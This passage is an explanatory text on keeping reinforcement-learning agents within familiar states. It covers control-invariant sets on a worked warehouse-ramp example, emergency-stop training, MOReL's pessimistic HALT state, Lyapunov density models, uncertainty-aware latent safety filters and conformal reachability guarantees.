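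The rule leaves out what the robot can learn from an answer. If the same crate arrangement will come up 30 times and the robot stores the helper's advice, one $2 question can replace 30. Asking more readily than under the rule therefore makes sense in the first weeks at a new site.

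## Training and planning to stay within familiar states

An agent can be in a familiar state and still have no action that keeps it among familiar ones. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent choosing between two actions, both common in its data, one of which leads inevitably to states that are rare in the data. A test of the current state does not detect the problem until the agent can no longer avoid those rare states. To prevent this, the agent needs a *control-invariant set*, a set of states that each have at least one action that keeps the agent in the set.

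### A ramp with eleven familiar cells

On a flat floor the warehouse robot can usually go back the way it came. Suppose instead that it rolls down a ramp three rows wide, which is too steep for it to stop or reverse. Each step takes it one column east, and it can keep its row or shift to a neighbouring one. Column 5 is level, so the robot can stop there. In training it visited 11 of the 15 cells. A program can find the ones where it can avoid leaving familiar ground:

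1. Mark every familiar cell.
2. Remove any marked cell from which no action leads to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 (level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept | Removed second | Removed first | Unfamiliar |
| B | Kept | Kept | Kept | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| C | Unfamiliar | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

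The robot can only roll from A4 to A5 or B5, which are both unfamiliar, so the program removes A4. It then removes A3, which leads only to A4 and the unfamiliar B4. A2 stays because the robot can still steer from there to B3. Nine cells remain. A test of single states would raise an alarm only in column 5, although the robot could no longer avoid leaving the familiar cells once it entered A3.

Unreliable steering shrinks the set much further. Suppose the robot sometimes tries to change rows but rolls straight on. A cell then stays in the set only if some action keeps the robot in the set whether or not the steering works. Only C2, C3, C4 and C5 meet this condition, so the robot has no acceptable starting cell in column 1.

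The calculation is based on familiarity, not safety. If the robot had an accident in C4 during training, the builder should unmark that cell before running the calculation. Only C5 would then remain, because every familiar route down the ramp passes through C4.

With continuous states, a program usually has to learn the set from data, and the learned set is rarely perfect. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), two learned safe sets for robot control violated the invariance condition in almost 1% of sampled states. Letting the robot leave the set if it could return within 45 steps reduced the failures to 0.62% for one set and 0.52% for the other.

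### Ending the episode when the agent leaves

The ramp calculation requires knowing where each action leads. An agent can instead learn which states to avoid if leaving the familiar set costs it reward in training. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, do this with emergency stops:

1. Record n runs by an expert. The states are enough, so a video without a record of the actions may do.
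2. For each state, calculate the share of runs that visit it.
3. Remove the least-visited states, as long as their shares add up to no more than a chosen allowance.
4. Train the agent with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but end the episode, with no further reward, whenever it leaves the remaining set.

A state from which leaving is unavoidable then brings little future reward, so the agent learns to avoid that state too. The expert's advantage over the best policy in the restricted environment is at most:

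J(π_e) − J(π̂*) ≤ H Σ h(s), summed over all removed states s.

J is the average total reward per episode, π_e is the expert's policy and π̂* is the best policy in the restricted environment. H is the number of steps in an episode, and h(s) is the chance that the expert visits s at least once in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Stopping at removed states would reduce the expert's reward only in episodes that enter one. The chance of such an episode is at most the sum of h(s) over the removed states, and the expert loses at most H in each. If an episode has 100 steps and the sum is 0.02, the average loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

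The builder has to estimate h(s) from recorded runs. The guarantee for these estimates is extremely conservative. With 100 states, it requires about 95 million runs to ensure with 95% confidence that estimating h(s) adds no more than 0.02 to the sum. Ainsworth and colleagues got very good results from as few as 10 runs in an experiment on FrozenLake, a slippery grid.

On the same grid, removing the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit had little effect on the final reward. The agent learned much faster because it had fewer states to explore and abandoned bad episodes early. Ainsworth and colleagues report that stopping episodes this way can speed up existing methods by an order of magnitude. They also tested HalfCheetah, where many agents flipped onto their backs and scooted along. Adding simple upper and lower limits on the state variables helped agents learn faster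 and end up with better policies.

The penalty works because no reward is negative. If the robot instead lost 0.1 for each step in the warehouse, one that hadn't learned to reach the bay would lose 10 over 100 steps, and it could avoid most of that loss by leaving the set immediately. To prevent this, the builder would have to deduct more than 10 for leaving. An agent can also avoid being stopped by never moving, since the expert was in the starting state too. To prevent that, Ainsworth and colleagues suggest ending the episode when the agent visits a state more often than the expert did.

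### Learning from a fixed log

Emergency stops still let the agent try things out, which isn't possible in offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent can learn a model of the environment from its log and train inside that model, but it may then learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, prevent much of this with an unknown state-action detector:

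(s, a) is known if D(P̂(·|s, a), P(·|s, a)) ≤ α can be guaranteed, and unknown otherwise.

P gives the true probability of each next state, P̂ gives the model's estimates, and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and P̂. If the robot slides on an oily cell 2% of the time and α = 0.001, the model's estimate of that probability must lie between 1.9% and 2.1%.

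In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where each step earns a large negative reward. This makes the model pessimistic. Where a pair is known, the model is nearly right, and where it is unknown, HALT is at least as bad as anything that could really happen. For any policy π:

J_model(π) ≤ J_true(π) + 2R·D₀/(1 − γ) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)².

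Here J is the total discounted reward, R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. D₀ is the total variation distance between the true distribution of starting states and the model's. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy's value can't exceed 100. If D₀ is 0 and α is 0.001, a policy that scores 70 in the model is worth at least about 50 in the real environment. With α = 0.01, the correction is 198, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

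Nobody can check the definition directly, because P is unknown. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that MOReL instead trains several models and classifies a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The models may agree on a wrong prediction, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. MOReL still achieved the best results of its time in 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

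The exploration algorithm R-MAX also divides states into known and unknown, based on visit counts, but it rewards the agent for entering unknown states. If the robot has never driven down a side aisle, R-MAX treats the aisle as the best place on the floor, while MOReL treats it as a place where the robot gets stuck forever. R-MAX therefore suits a simulator, where a jammed crate does no harm, but MOReL is a better fit for a robot that can't experiment safely.

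MOReL's avoidance of unknown state-action pairs can greatly reduce its return if the best policy depends on something the log doesn't cover. Even with unlimited data and perfect planning, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the best policy reaches an unknown pair. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the allowed shortfall is about 73 if T is always 100 and about 1.3 if T is always 500.

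### The least familiar moment ahead

A Lyapunov density model does for continuous states roughly what the removal procedure does on the ramp. It assigns each state and action the score:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−log P(sₜ, aₜ)],

where P is now the density of the training data. The score describes the least familiar moment on the most familiar route available. To learn it, the program starts with G = −log P and repeatedly applies:

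G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), minₐ′ G(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the state that follows. Suppose one action has a density of 0.2 but leads unavoidably to densities of 0.1 and then 0.001. Another has a density of 0.05 and lets the agent stay at 0.04 or more indefinitely. With a threshold of 0.01, a plain density test accepts both actions. The Lyapunov density model rates the first at 0.001 and the second at 0.04 (converted back from logarithms), so it rules out the first.

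Looking further ahead with a plain density test doesn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every planning horizon. In the ten-step case, an agent starts at 0 on a number line and earns reward for moving right. The data contains ten common moves to the right, which end at position 10, where every recorded action is rare. A ten-step plan to the right passes the test because it ends before the agent has to take one of those rare actions. But once the agent has taken the first step, the data contains no common way back. If it had gone left instead, it could have reached a position where staying put was common.

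How much of the familiar region remains depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues found that almost none of the densest region remained when the data came from small random actions in an unstable system, but most of it remained when the data came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system.

They used the scores to restrict a planner in three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopper, landing a spacecraft and controlling a patient's blood glucose. When each method used its best threshold, their planner earned more reward than planners restricted by a density model or by disagreement between models. The guarantee assumes that actions have predictable results. Its exact form also assumes that the program has learned G perfectly.

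### Filtering a robot's actions

A robot that works from camera images may have a world model that compresses each image into a short description z and predicts how z will change. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use such a model to override risky actions. Leaving out a discount factor, their safety value is:

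V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where ℓ(z) is negative in a failure and z′ is the predicted next description. This is the rule for G with the minimum and maximum swapped. If V is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter checks V for the predicted next state. If V is too low, it substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

The predictions can be badly wrong outside the training data. When a simulated car headed into a region absent from that data, the world model predicted that the car would jump to somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next description and calculate a score u for how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network predicts. Any transition with u above a calibrated threshold counts as a failure. V is then negative in uncertain states and in states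 from which the robot can't avoid reaching one, like A3 on the ramp.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each version made 1,000 attempts:

| What counts as a failure | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
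| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and all uncertainty, including random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting disagreement as failure prevented a third of the remaining failures. Counting all uncertainty as failure prevented slightly more but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

The networks can also all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car in a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had not been trained on the zone, but their predictions still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It uses the lowest V within some distance of the next prediction, and this distance grows with recent errors. The filter steered the car away in time, but after its cautious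 start it can react to a change only once a prediction has been wrong.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a latent safety filter, like any monitor that relies on a network's features, cannot tell a safe state from an unsafe one if both have the same features.

### Verifying a limited number of steps

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, set a more modest goal: a guaranteed chance of staying safe for K steps. Their method learns a model of the environment and uses separate runs to calibrate an error margin for each future step. The predicted state plus its margin gives a set of states the agent might reach at that step. The policy passes from a given start if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. If it passes from m of N random starts, the guaranteed chance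 of a safe run is at least:

(m/N − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here α is the permitted chance that a run leaves its margins, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starts. Ma and colleagues used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so even a policy that passed every test run would be guaranteed only about an 83% chance of success on a new run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs start in the same way as the test runs.

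The policy and the margins are trained together, starting with a small K. K increases by one whenever the policy meets the safety and coverage targets, and after a fixed number of training rounds. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the trained policy was guaranteed a high chance of staying safe for at least 50 steps. None of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

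### Widening the set without losing control

The main objection to keeping an agent within familiar states is that it may never learn anything better. Standing still is often the easiest way to stay in familiar states. When Kang and colleagues set a strict threshold, their hopper stood still instead of travelling to its target. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, some drone controllers had guarantees for long periods only because the drones stayed roughly in place. The warehouse robot would never discover a shorter route through an aisle it hadn't driven.

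An agent confined to familiar states can still improve, because confinement restricts where it goes and not how it combines what it knows. Ainsworth and colleagues built emergency stops from the states visited by deliberately weakened experts, and the resulting policies still did well. But the robot cannot go through an aisle missing from the record, however it recombines familiar states.

It is better to widen the set of familiar states in controlled steps. Ainsworth and colleagues propose training first with the stops and then in the full environment, or enlarging the set gradually, but they didn't test either plan. Widening can work when the model is exact, as in Rosolia and Borrelli's controller, whose plans can cross new states as long as they end in a stored one.

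Some additions enlarge the set more than others. If somebody carries the ramp robot to B5 and confirms that it can stand there safely, B5 joins the set. This also restores A4, which now has an exit to B5, and A3, which has an exit to A4, so one visit adds three cells. Adding B4 instead would restore only A3, for a total of two new cells.

A wider set usually changes the policy, which can invalidate the old alarm threshold. To account for this, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) assumes a limit on how far scores can rise from one policy to the next and adds an allowance to the threshold. The choice of score also matters. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), error margins based on the model's mistakes kept their guaranteed coverage when the controller and starting states changed, while margins based on the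 positions of the states could lose it.

The warehouse robot's builder could begin with empty aisles next to familiar ones, because the robot can back out of them, and run it at low speed with a person watching. The robot can't undo a push that jams a crate in the doorway, so the builder should have it practise such pushes in a simulator or keep them out of the set.
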